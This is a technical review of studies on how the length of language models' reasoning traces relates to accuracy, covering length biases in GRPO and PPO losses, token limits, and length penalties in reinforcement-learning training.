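*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checks which answer a model would give after each portion of a single reasoning trace. Models sometimes reached the correct answer, continued, and ended with a wrong one. Stopping each trace at its first correct answer would have raised accuracy, but no real system could match that gain, because it requires knowing the solution and includes lucky guesses. Accuracy still improved with more computation, so longer reasoning helped on balance even though it turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

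Experiments that train models on short traces provide weaker evidence that longer reasoning is harmful. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces for 1,000 problems. Each problem had ten traces, and the versions were trained on the shortest, the longest or a random one. They scored 57.9%, 56.0% and 56.3% respectively on the mathematics competitions. The differences are small, and the shortest traces were probably also correct more often, so their length may not explain the higher score.

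The best-supported explanation is that a model writes more when it is struggling, and that a bad start causes both the length and the error. *Re²* drew its 128 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepScaleR, and found that accuracy fell with length on individual problems as well as overall. The researchers then cut wrong answers to their first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% and had the model continue from there. For most of the wrong answers, continuing from the first 20% was markedly less accurate than starting fresh, and longer openings lowered accuracy further.

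The paper illustrates this with two answers to a competition problem about complex numbers, in which a line has to touch a circle at exactly one point. The short answer derives the equation of the line, sets its distance from the circle's centre equal to the radius, and gets the correct result. The long answer derives the same correct equation but then starts again with coordinates, puts two points in the wrong places, and replaces the equation with a wrong one. The paper presents this as a misguided start, but the example fits at least as well with the idea that extra reasoning does harm. Evidently both misguided starts and harmful extra reasoning occur, and long failures may often combine them.

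Word counts also fit the struggling explanation. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that a model was changing course. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 95 of these words in correct answers to the mathematics problems and 352 in wrong ones. Longer answers contain more of them, but when answers of similar length were compared, the correct ones still had fewer in almost all cases, with the exception of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics.

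*Re²* trained models to abandon a failing attempt and start over. Under ordinary training, wrong answers were noticeably longer than correct ones, partly because models kept trying to fix flawed beginnings. When models could restart, the difference largely disappeared. The method explains some of this change, since a restart ends an attempt that might have become a long wrong answer. The result still suggests that failed attempts at repair account for much of the extra length.

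A bad start can produce the entire link between length and error, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model answers one problem 100 times. In 70 attempts it finds a good approach, writes 4,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other 30 it starts badly, writes 10,000 tokens and is right 20% of the time. The correct answers then average about 4,500 tokens and the wrong ones about 8,600, although length makes no difference within either group. Cutting the bad attempts off at 4,000 tokens would not fix their approach.

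The explanation that answers run long because the model is struggling fits some models better than others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* argues that the longest traces from QwQ and Qwen3 often just contain more needless checking. That may be why QwQ-32B lost the least accuracy on its longest answers in Hassid and colleagues' results.

### Comparing answers that follow the same plan

If a bad approach causes both length and error, the two should be unrelated among answers that take the same approach. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this with 25 models in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They drew many answers from each model to each question and looked for pairs that followed the same plan but in which one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. They masked the numbers in both texts and had a language model judge whether the plans matched. They then subtracted the accuracy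 of the shorter answers from that of the longer ones.

For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the ordinary correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. Among answers with the same plan, the disadvantage of long answers fell to about zero. The pooled results for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, are the longer answers' gains or losses in accuracy, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The last column repeats the test with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the judge.

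| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The middle row pools the original judge's results for 13 models, including Qwen3, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Their longer answers were half a percentage point less accurate, a much smaller gap than the 12 to 19 points that Hassid and colleagues found between random and longest answers.

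Longer answers improved the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models' scores on MATH-500 by 1.9 points, and the 8-billion-parameter version also gained 4.6 points on GSM8K. Other developers' models with the same starting point, teacher and training recipe showed no benefit, so Wang and Reid attribute the gains to something peculiar to DeepSeek's released weights. Some models without reasoning training also improved on GSM8K; Mistral-7B gained 7.9 points.

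The drop from −0.252 to zero is not clear-cut because it compares a correlation with a difference in accuracy, and Wang and Reid don't specify whether they calculated the correlation within each question or across all questions. If they calculated it across all questions, comparing answers to the same question would by itself remove the effect of difficulty, and matching the plans might have added little.

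Matching plans also excludes many of the long failures that *Re²* describes, because a model that abandons one approach for another has not followed the same plan as one that went straight to the solution. Wang and Reid's result is therefore compatible with Hassid and colleagues' finding, and someone choosing between several unread answers still has reason to avoid the longest. But Wang and Reid's result gives little reason to expect the same reasoning to be more accurate in fewer words.

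### What the extra words do

Wang and Reid also examined what the longer answers added. They had a model label the extra text using ten categories, such as restating a point, elaborating on it, checking a step or substituting a result back into the problem, and did not tell it which answer was correct. They then compared pairs in which only the longer answer was right with pairs in which only the shorter one was.

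Elaboration and restatement were about equally common whether the longer or the shorter answer was correct, in every group of models. Checking was more common when the longer answer was correct, both in the DeepSeek models and in independently trained ones. In the DeepSeek models, substituting a result back into the problem was also more common in those cases. A second model and two methods based on word counts gave broadly similar results. This doesn't prove that checking made the longer answers correct, because a model may check its work more readily when it is already on the right track.

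In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid had models rewrite reasoning traces in a concise and a verbose version, with the same calculations in the same order. They masked the numbers so that the target model couldn't copy the result, then gave each version to one of four target models to complete the answer. On eight benchmarks, the verbose version typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points when a language model checked that the two versions were equivalent.

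The benefit varied widely. It was positive in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but only under a lenient rule that counted a gain on either of two equivalence checks. On a coin-flip tracking task, the verbose version raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16 points but lowered that of the related Qwen3-30B-A3B by 21 points.

Masking the numbers also favours the verbose version. In one of the paper's examples, a boy has six toys, buys eight, gives away five and doubles what is left. Once masked, the concise version is mostly blanks joined by arithmetic signs, while the verbose one still describes toys being bought and given away. When Wang and Reid masked the numbers more aggressively, the median advantage of verbose text on four arithmetic benchmarks more than tripled. They treat that result as a stress test, not an estimate of how much verbosity helps in normal use.

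Length alone did not produce the gain. In a related test on GSM8K, the researchers padded a concise trace with fluent text that contained no reasoning. This changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points across six models. Real reasoning of similar length gave higher accuracy than the padded text on every model, by 2 to 25 points. But on a benchmark of commonsense questions, the most verbose reasoning made two of four models less accurate than the concise version did.

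### Can a model judge what counts as the same plan?

All the same-plan results depend on a language model's judgment that two answers take the same approach, and "the same approach" has no precise definition. On GSM8K, a program first checked that both answers performed the same arithmetic operations in the same order of dependence. The program can't do this for the more symbolic MATH-500 problems, so the main results depend on the language model's judgment alone.

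To test the judge on rewritten GSM8K traces, Wang and Reid compared 5,562 of its decisions with those of Claude Sonnet. The two agreed 88.3% of the time. That sounds high, but both accepted most pairs, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.883 − 0.717) / (1 − 0.717) ≈ 0.59

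A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the judge's decisions are informative but often debatable.

The errors can also favour verbose or concise answers. In the rewriting experiment, the language model accepted verbose versions more often than concise ones, while the algorithmic check accepted concise versions more often. On GSM8K, the algorithmic check accepted 28.8% of the shared rewriting model's concise rewrites and 12.9% of its verbose ones. It also produced estimates of the benefit of verbosity that were three to four times as large as those from the language model.

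The second set of judgments from Claude Opus 4.8 makes the main same-plan finding more credible. Opus reviewed 6,065 pairs, including every pair in which only one answer was correct, and the estimate for the independently trained models stayed close to zero. The estimate for models without reasoning training moved from slightly positive to clearly negative. Wang and Reid checked their judges only against other language models, so they would have missed any mistake that all these models share about what makes two plans the same.

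## Why does reinforcement learning make answers longer or shorter?

A model may write longer answers after reinforcement learning because it has learned to check its work. But length also depends on how the training software averages the loss, where it cuts answers off, which problems the model trains on and how long the model's answers were to begin with. Any of these can change length a lot with little effect on accuracy.

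### How GRPO divides by length

GRPO combines the advantages of a group of answers into a loss, a number that each update reduces:

loss = −(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ]

G is the number of answers to the question, |oᵢ| is the length of answer i in tokens, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t of that answer, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the answer. The clip function removes any gain from moving this ratio beyond a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. Some versions also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

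When an update begins, every ratio is 1, so the push on each token is the answer's advantage divided by its length, ignoring the factor 1/G, which is the same for all answers. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, GRPO pushes each token down by 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only by 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. If the model's first word determines which of these two answers it writes, training discourages the word that leads to the short answer ten times as strongly as the word that leads to the long one, so over many updates the model's wrong answers get longer.

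The effect is reversed for correct answers. With an advantage of +1, GRPO pushes each token of a 100-token answer up by 0.01 and each token of a 1,000-token answer up by 0.001, so short correct answers gain probability faster.

These effects oppose each other. In a group with 4 correct answers out of 16, the correct answers' advantages add up to about +6.9 and the wrong ones' to about −6.9, and the two totals always cancel. Dividing by length should therefore make wrong answers longer than correct ones, rather than lengthen all answers. The average length can still rise, because a correct answer can only shrink so far, while a wrong one can grow up to the token limit.

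*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging, its wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. The paper singles out only GRPO's averaging and one other method for this, so problem difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Taking the division out

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the best-known account of this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that it may explain part of the growth in length that others had read as emerging reasoning. Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's own length. With a constant of 1,000, each token gets a push of 0.001 in both the 100-token failure and the 1,000-token one.

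When the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy. Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Its accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, which could easily be mistaken for emerging long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length.

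The comparison changes two things at once, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. The effect isn't always visible. In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with both methods, and answers averaged 3,772 tokens with GRPO and 3,756 with Dr. GRPO, with accuracies of 41.0% and 41.4%. Both runs had shortened the model's answers considerably, so GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers must have been weak compared with whatever was shortening them.

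The same bias appears in software for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method GRPO is based on. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked did. Two of these belonged to projects that had described growing length as the emergence of long reasoning. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

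Dividing by length does make updates less noisy. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the updates from individual answers with their average over 128 answers, and found that the variance grew in proportion to an answer's length. Without some correction, a few long answers can make training erratic. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as reducing bias but making updates noisier.

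*DAPO* handles length differently, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group:

push on each token = advantage / total tokens in the group

DAPO gives every token in a group the same weight. If a group contains 1,100 tokens, each has a weight of 1/1,100, whether it comes from a short answer or a long one. DAPO's developers wanted long answers to count for more, so that the model would learn from the good ones and unlearn the gibberish in the bad ones. The change raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%. The developers valued it mainly for making training more stable and letting length increase "more healthily".

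The token average is also biased. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that it splits answers into correct and wrong groups whose total weights each depend on the group's average length. If correct answers average 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 3,000, the wrong answers have three times as much influence on the update. Under GRPO's own averaging, the two groups have equal influence.

### When the division shortens answers

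Dividing by length can also make answers shorter overall. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images, with GRPO and with a variant called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), changing only the loss. Answers became longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO.

GSPO computes one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios, which again divides each token's contribution to the update by the answer's length. It also clips whole answers at a time. The researchers explain that, with the usual settings, clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, so the bias towards short correct answers has the larger effect. Their fix, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division.

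Before training, the image model averaged 39.2% on six benchmarks. It reached 44.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with GSPO, almost the same gain, although answer length moved in opposite directions in the two runs. It reached 45.6% with LUSPO.

The gains from LUSPO were larger for a text model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. With LUSPO, the model's answers averaged 11,014 tokens and its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 76.3%. With GSPO, the figures were 6,757 tokens and 59.2%. Liu, Yin and colleagues take the faster growth in length as a sign of greater capability. Some of the extra length may well have helped, but LUSPO also changes how much each long answer contributes to learning. The model could have improved for that reason and written more as a side effect.

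### Do penalties for failure lengthen answers?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, that training lengthens answers when most of them fail and shortens them when enough succeed. In their account, answers grow longer first, and accuracy may improve afterwards because the extra text sometimes happens to lead to a correct answer, which training then reinforces.

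Their argument starts with PPO, which uses a second network, the value model, to estimate at every token how well the answer will turn out. A setting called λ, usually 0.95, controls how far the final result carries back to earlier tokens. Their theorem assumes that the reward arrives only at the last token and that the value estimate changes by at most a small amount, ε, from one token to the next. It also assumes that the software averages the loss over the answer's length, T. For long answers and λ below 1:

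average loss ∝ −R / (T × (1 − λ)), with an error of up to about ε / (1 − λ)

R is the reward minus the value model's last estimate, and has the same sign as the reward. With R = −0.5 and λ = 0.95, the main term is 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.001 for a 10,000-token one, so training penalizes a long failed answer less than a short one. When R is positive, it reinforces a short successful answer more than a long one. If λ is 1, the main term doesn't depend on length, but the possible error grows with length.

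The error term weakens this result. If the value estimate changes by 0.001 per token, the error can reach 0.02, which is twice the main term for a 1,000-token answer. The factor 1/T comes entirely from averaging over length, because the token advantages add up to about R / (1 − λ) however long the answer is. The theorem therefore describes the common implementation of PPO rather than the published algorithm.

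PPO can lengthen failed answers even without the averaging. With λ at 0.95 and a value estimate that barely changes, a token 100 places before the end of a failed answer receives only about 0.6% of the penalty given to the last token. The model is therefore penalized far less for continuing than for stopping.

To test the theory, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer received a reward of −0.5. As answers got longer, the loss fell, which the researchers call direct evidence that reducing the loss drives length. The growth in length is better evidence than the falling loss, because the model had no correct answers to learn from and training can't have been reinforcing reasoning that worked. The falling loss is weak evidence because their formula gives longer failures a smaller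 loss anyway.

### The dispute over GRPO

Fatemi and colleagues object to the simpler account of length division in GRPO because a longer answer has not only a larger divisor but also more tokens to add up. In the example above, 1,000 pushes of 0.001 and 100 pushes of 0.01 both total 1.

One of the paper's two theorems concerns the end marker, the token that stops an answer. If the advantage is negative, lowering the end marker's probability reduces the loss, which favours continuing. If the advantage is positive, raising that probability reduces the loss. The proof holds all earlier tokens fixed. In practice, GRPO also lowers the probability of the earlier tokens in a failed answer, each of which continued the answer instead of ending it. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether answers get longer overall.

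The other theorem compares two correct answers with the same advantage but different lengths. If their first tokens are about equally likely and clipping doesn't interfere, the shorter answer's first token generally gets the stronger push. The theorem relies mainly on the ratio of the two lengths, which comes from dividing by length. The two groups of researchers therefore agree more than the objection suggests. The totals cancel, but a model chooses one token at a time, and the push on each choice still depends on the length of the answer that follows.

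GRPO also differed from PPO on problems the model couldn't solve, shortening its answers where PPO had lengthened them. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four such problems, its outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Their graph tracks the shortest answers, so others may have been longer. If every answer fails, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty is left. The researchers suspect that short answers incur less of it.

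Both methods shortened the model's answers on three sets of four AIME problems that it could sometimes solve, with initial success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. In every set, length fell as accuracy rose. About five in six answers to the hardest set were wrong at the start, so a majority of failures isn't enough to make answers grow. The theory also predicts that length will eventually fall as a model solves more of its training problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers kept growing as its accuracy rose, which fits the theory only if its training set still contained many problems it couldn't solve.

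Fatemi and colleagues propose using this effect deliberately, by following ordinary training with a short phase on problems the model can sometimes solve. With PPO and just eight mathematics problems, they cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The average rose because accuracy on multiple-choice science questions increased by 12.5 points, while accuracy on each of the three mathematics benchmarks fell by between 1.2 and 3.2 points. The reward also penalized answers that lacked the required format, so the science gain may partly reflect better formatting.

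### A token limit works like a length penalty

Training software usually gives a truncated answer no reward, so a low token limit penalizes long answers even if the reward doesn't depend on length. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by training DeepScaleR-1.5B further with plain GRPO, a reward for correctness alone and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model's developers had trained it with limits that rose from about 8,000 to 24,000 tokens.

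The average answer on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 5,118 to 3,775 tokens, which was shorter than the answers from two of the three tested methods that explicitly restrain length. Developers of such methods often train with a similar limit, so the limit itself may cause some of the shortening they credit to their methods.

Average accuracy rose slightly, from 52.4% to 53.6%. Most of this gain came from AIME 2024, which the researchers had also used to choose the best version of the model. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.3 points. The evaluation cut answers off at about 8,000 tokens, which also favours a model that writes less. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, answers shrank from 4,860 to 1,515 tokens and accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5%.

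Accuracy also became unstable and declined as training continued. To find out why, Wang, Yu and colleagues took answers of up to 8,000 tokens from the original model, cut them to 4,000 and graded them again. About 29% of the correct answers now failed, and most of these had lost only the final result or the closing steps. Training would have made the model less likely to produce the sound reasoning in those answers. *DAPO* provides some support for this explanation. When its developers left truncated answers out of the loss, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%.

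### The training problems and the grader

The choice of training problems can determine whether answers get longer or shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues first trained their image model with GSPO on ViRL39K, a set of questions about charts, diagrams and science, and its answers became much shorter. When they added mathematics problems from DAPO-MATH-17K, answers grew longer instead. They attribute the growth to the more complex reasoning that the added problems require.

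That is a plausible reason for a model to write more, but the scores don't show a benefit. GSPO averaged 43.6% on the six image benchmarks both times. The extra mathematics practice may have helped on text problems that these benchmarks don't cover. On the image tasks, neither the growth nor the collapse in length was much of a guide to how good the model became.

The reward also affects length. In the experiments on audio questions, plain GRPO shrank answers to almost nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* reports that when reasoning was rewarded for meeting a list of written criteria, answers grew uncontrollably unless a length penalty was applied, and the extra text brought no matching gain in accuracy.

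Better grading doesn't necessarily prevent this drift. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models of varying quality graded the answers during training. On legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens, respectively, to about 4,900, and length increased with every grader. In another run from the same experiments, the average answer fell from 808 tokens to about one within 40 steps, and the model scored worse than before training.

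### Where the model starts

Some models begin with answers that are too short for the task, and others with answers full of repetition. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained models of both kinds with GRPO on the same 7,500 mathematics problems:

| Model | Length before | Length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 391 | 3,115 | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5,237 | 3,772 | 15.9% | 41.0% |
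| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,736 | 3,620 | 21.3% | 51.2% |

Google had trained Gemma to follow instructions and answer concisely. The researchers say its longer attempts succeeded more often, so training reinforced them and its answers grew longer. The two Qwen models started out repetitive, and their answers grew shorter as they learned to stop repeating themselves. All three models became more accurate, so the direction of the change in length does not indicate whether a model improved.

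The token limit probably contributed to both trends. It was 3,072 tokens during training, well below the Qwen models' average length beforehand, so truncation alone would have pushed them toward shorter answers. Gemma's answers were close to the limit on every benchmark, from 2,938 tokens on the easiest to 3,205 on one of the harder ones. If the model had adjusted its reasoning to the problem, the lengths would probably have varied more. The researchers' own method also gave Gemma slightly higher accuracy, 11.7%, with only 2,399 tokens, so GRPO evidently made its answers longer than necessary.

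Other models that start out wordy also tend to give shorter answers after reinforcement learning. In *CODEREASONER*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate a stronger model's explanations of what a program does when it runs. Such imitation can leave a model with long, repetitive reasoning, so they followed it with GRPO, which made the reasoning more concise and accurate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median answer also got shorter when Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B were trained on programming problems, whether the rewards were accurate or deliberately made unreliable.

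### Longer answers to problems the model can already solve

*Anti-Length Shift* found that answers grew longer on problems the model always solved. This growth needs a different explanation, because every advantage on these problems is zero, so training on them does not directly change answer length. The growth appeared in both the training data and held-out tests. It occurred both under reinforcement learning and when the model learned by imitating worked solutions.

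The researchers looked for a cause by counting words such as "however" and "wait". During reinforcement learning, these words became more common on problems the model always solved, and increased even more on hard problems, which it solved less than 60% of the time. They conclude that the model learns to hesitate and check on hard problems and then does so on all problems, because the same network answers both kinds. Each "wait" tends to start another passage, so a small change in word choice can add many tokens.

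This explanation is fairly convincing, but the word counts only show that hesitation and length rise together. A direct test would be to train one copy of the model on hard problems and another on easy ones, then compare their answers to the same easy questions. If the explanation is right, the extra length on easy problems is a useless by-product of a habit that may help on hard ones.

### Which causes could reflect better reasoning?

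A change in length can reflect better reasoning if training reinforced longer or shorter answers because they were right more often. Some of the growth under Dr. GRPO may reflect better reasoning, since rewards rose as well and the method does not divide by answer length. Gemma's early growth may too, if its longer attempts succeeded more often. The Qwen models' shortening could also reflect better reasoning, to the extent that they dropped repetition and not just text beyond the token limit.

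The division by length makes the strength of training on an answer depend on its length, regardless of its content, so the resulting changes in length can't reflect better reasoning. Neither can PPO's growth in length on problems the model never solved, nor GRPO's collapse on them. A tight token limit can teach a model to omit needless steps, but it shortens answers whether or not the model learns which steps to omit. Growth in length on problems the model already solves isn't evidence about its reasoning on those problems, though it may be a side effect of progress on harder ones.

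Plotting correct and wrong answers separately would help distinguish these causes. *Residual Advantage* (2026) does this for a single run of a 4-billion-parameter model, with a reward that penalized length only in correct answers. Correct answers grew but stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while wrong ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. A single average would hide this difference. The average can also change when the lengths of correct and wrong answers stay the same. If correct answers average 4,000 tokens and wrong ones 10,000, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% lowers the overall average from 7,000 to 5,200 tokens.

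## What happens to accuracy when length becomes part of the reward?

Developers have often added a length penalty to the reward, usually to save computing costs. In effect, this tests whether long answers fail because they are long. If they do, training a model to write shorter ones should make it more accurate. Moderate penalties often remove a third to a half of the tokens with little change in accuracy, but severe ones can ruin performance on hard problems. Some penalized models become more accurate, though the gain depends on when the penalty applies, how hard the problems are and how many tokens the test allows.

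### A small penalty on long correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a penalty that several later studies reuse. It lowers the reward for a correct answer according to how its length compares with the model's other correct answers to the same problem:

reward if correct = 1 − α × σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation of length)

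A wrong answer earns 0. The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the correct answers to a problem average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, and α is 0.2. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens then earns about 0.95, one of 4,000 earns 0.90, and one of 5,000 earns about 0.85. Every correct answer earns at least 0.8, however long it is, so it always earns more than a wrong one. Because lengths are compared only within the same problem, hard problems that need long answers don't incur a larger penalty.

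Arora and Zanette used this reward to train two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. Across five test sets, the larger model could halve its tokens while losing less than 5% of its accuracy. With α at 0.2, it used 83% fewer tokens on the primary-school problems of GSM8K but only 27% fewer on AIME 2024, where its accuracy fell by about 4%. The model had evidently been writing a lot of unnecessary text, mostly on easy problems.

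This is evidence that some tokens are unnecessary, but not that shorter answers are more accurate. Accuracy generally falls as the length penalty gets stronger. The AIME results are also fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora and Zanette reported that the 7-billion-parameter model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME and became slightly more accurate. The later version reports the same reduction in tokens but a 3.3-point drop in accuracy, which is one problem out of 30.

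The paper also proves that the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy in an idealized setting, where every problem has a correct response and the model can give any probability to any response, separately for each problem. The ideal model always gives the shortest correct response, which would usually be the answer alone. The proof therefore leaves out the main reason for writing a trace, which is that a real model often can't find the answer without one. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* makes a related argument, using a small penalty on each reasoning token so that training favours the shortest route to a correct answer.

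### Waiting until the model is right

Yuan and colleagues achieved a much larger gain in accuracy by delaying the penalty. Their method, Short-RL, applies a length penalty only to correct answers that are more than a set number of tokens longer than the shortest correct one (200 tokens on logic puzzles). The penalty also switches off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls more than five points below its best level so far.

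Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles involving two to eight people and compared Short-RL with the length penalties from Kimi k1.5, ThinkPrune, and Arora and Zanette. The Kimi k1.5 penalty also applies to long wrong answers, and they used it in a second phase, after ordinary training. ThinkPrune penalizes correct answers that exceed a length limit.

| Reward | Accuracy | Mean length over training | Final length |
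|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 79% | 1,477 | 2,632 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 889 | 535 |
| Kimi penalty, second phase | 82% | 1,477 | 763 |
| ThinkPrune | 76% | 832 | 793 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 68% | 772 | 843 |

Short-RL raised accuracy by 14 points and cut the average length over training by 40%. By the end of training, its answers were about 80% shorter than those from ordinary training. This is the strongest result in favour of short answers, but brevity is unlikely to explain the whole accuracy gain, because two of the other penalties in the table also produced answers of around 800 tokens and both lowered accuracy.

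Timing probably matters more. Of the three penalties that applied during the main run, Short-RL produced the shortest answers at the end but the longest on average over training. Shorter answers therefore look better if we compare final lengths, but worse if we compare averages over training. Being able to write at length early on seems to have helped the model learn the puzzles, after which it could drop much of the text. Accuracy also fell when the researchers removed the 200-token tolerance or kept the penalty on almost all the time.

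Short-RL shortened completions on mathematics but hardly changed accuracy. Yuan and colleagues added it to three existing training set-ups, where it cut the average completion length over training by 33%, 11% and 21%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 47.2% to 48.0% in the first set-up, fell from 43.0% to 42.9% in the second, and rose from 42.2% to 43.9% in the third. About four-fifths of each gain comes from AIME 2024, where the model solved one more problem in the first set-up and two more in the third.

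### Accuracy peaks at a middle length

Testing a single length penalty shows accuracy at only two or three lengths. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* covers more lengths by training many versions of the same models with penalties of different strengths. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. All three trained on mathematics, and the DeepSeek model also trained separately on programming problems.

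The researchers tried three penalties on the DeepSeek model. One was Arora and Zanette's. Another, called DRPO, gives shorter correct answers more weight but never discourages a correct answer for being long. The third, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), charges more per token on problems that the model usually solves:

reward = correctness − β × length × share of answers that are correct

Correctness is 1 or 0, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the share of correct answers has a minimum of one answer in the group. With 16 answers per problem, the penalty per token is 14 times as large on a problem the model solves 14 times as on one it solves once. Unlike Arora and Zanette's penalty, ALP also penalizes tokens in wrong answers. For the two Qwen3 models, the researchers compared ALP only with training without a penalty.

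In most cases, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The DeepSeek model followed this pattern on all four mathematics benchmarks, under all three penalties, and on two programming benchmarks. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. The best version trained with ALP scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with answers of over 12,000.

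A length penalty can improve a model that would otherwise have become too wordy, but raising the penalty too far lowers accuracy. Heavily penalized models might have done badly just because they processed fewer tokens in training, so the researchers compared DeepSeek models after equal computing time. The models with short answers still did worse, even though they had completed more training steps.

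Not every model and benchmark showed this peak. Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty matched or slightly beat its best penalized versions. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models. It rose from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, even though the latter did worse with its longest answers on AIME 2024. The researchers suspect that even the longest answers were too short to reach the peak on AIME 2025. The exact position of a peak is uncertain, because the gap between 24.7% and 19.5% is only about one and a half of the 30 problems. The similar pattern across several benchmarks and penalties is better evidence than any one pair of scores.

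### The most common answer and the spread around it

Accuracy can fall as answers get longer even while the model's most common answer is right more often. The same study showed this by sampling each model many times per problem and grouping matching answers. Sample accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Mode accuracy is the share of problems on which the most common answer, the mode, is correct. "Mode leakage" is the average share of answers that differ from the mode, which measures how widely answers spread.

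In an invented example, two versions of a model each answer two problems ten times:

| Version | First problem | Second problem | Sample accuracy | Mode accuracy | Mode leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | 9 right, 1 wrong | 3 right, 6 sharing one wrong answer, 1 other | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Longer answers | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers | 4 right, 6 different wrong answers | 55% | 100% | 45% |

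On the second problem, the version with shorter answers usually makes the same mistake each time. The version with longer answers has mostly stopped making that mistake but now makes many different ones. The correct answer is its most common answer on both problems, even though it gives fewer correct answers overall than the version with shorter answers.

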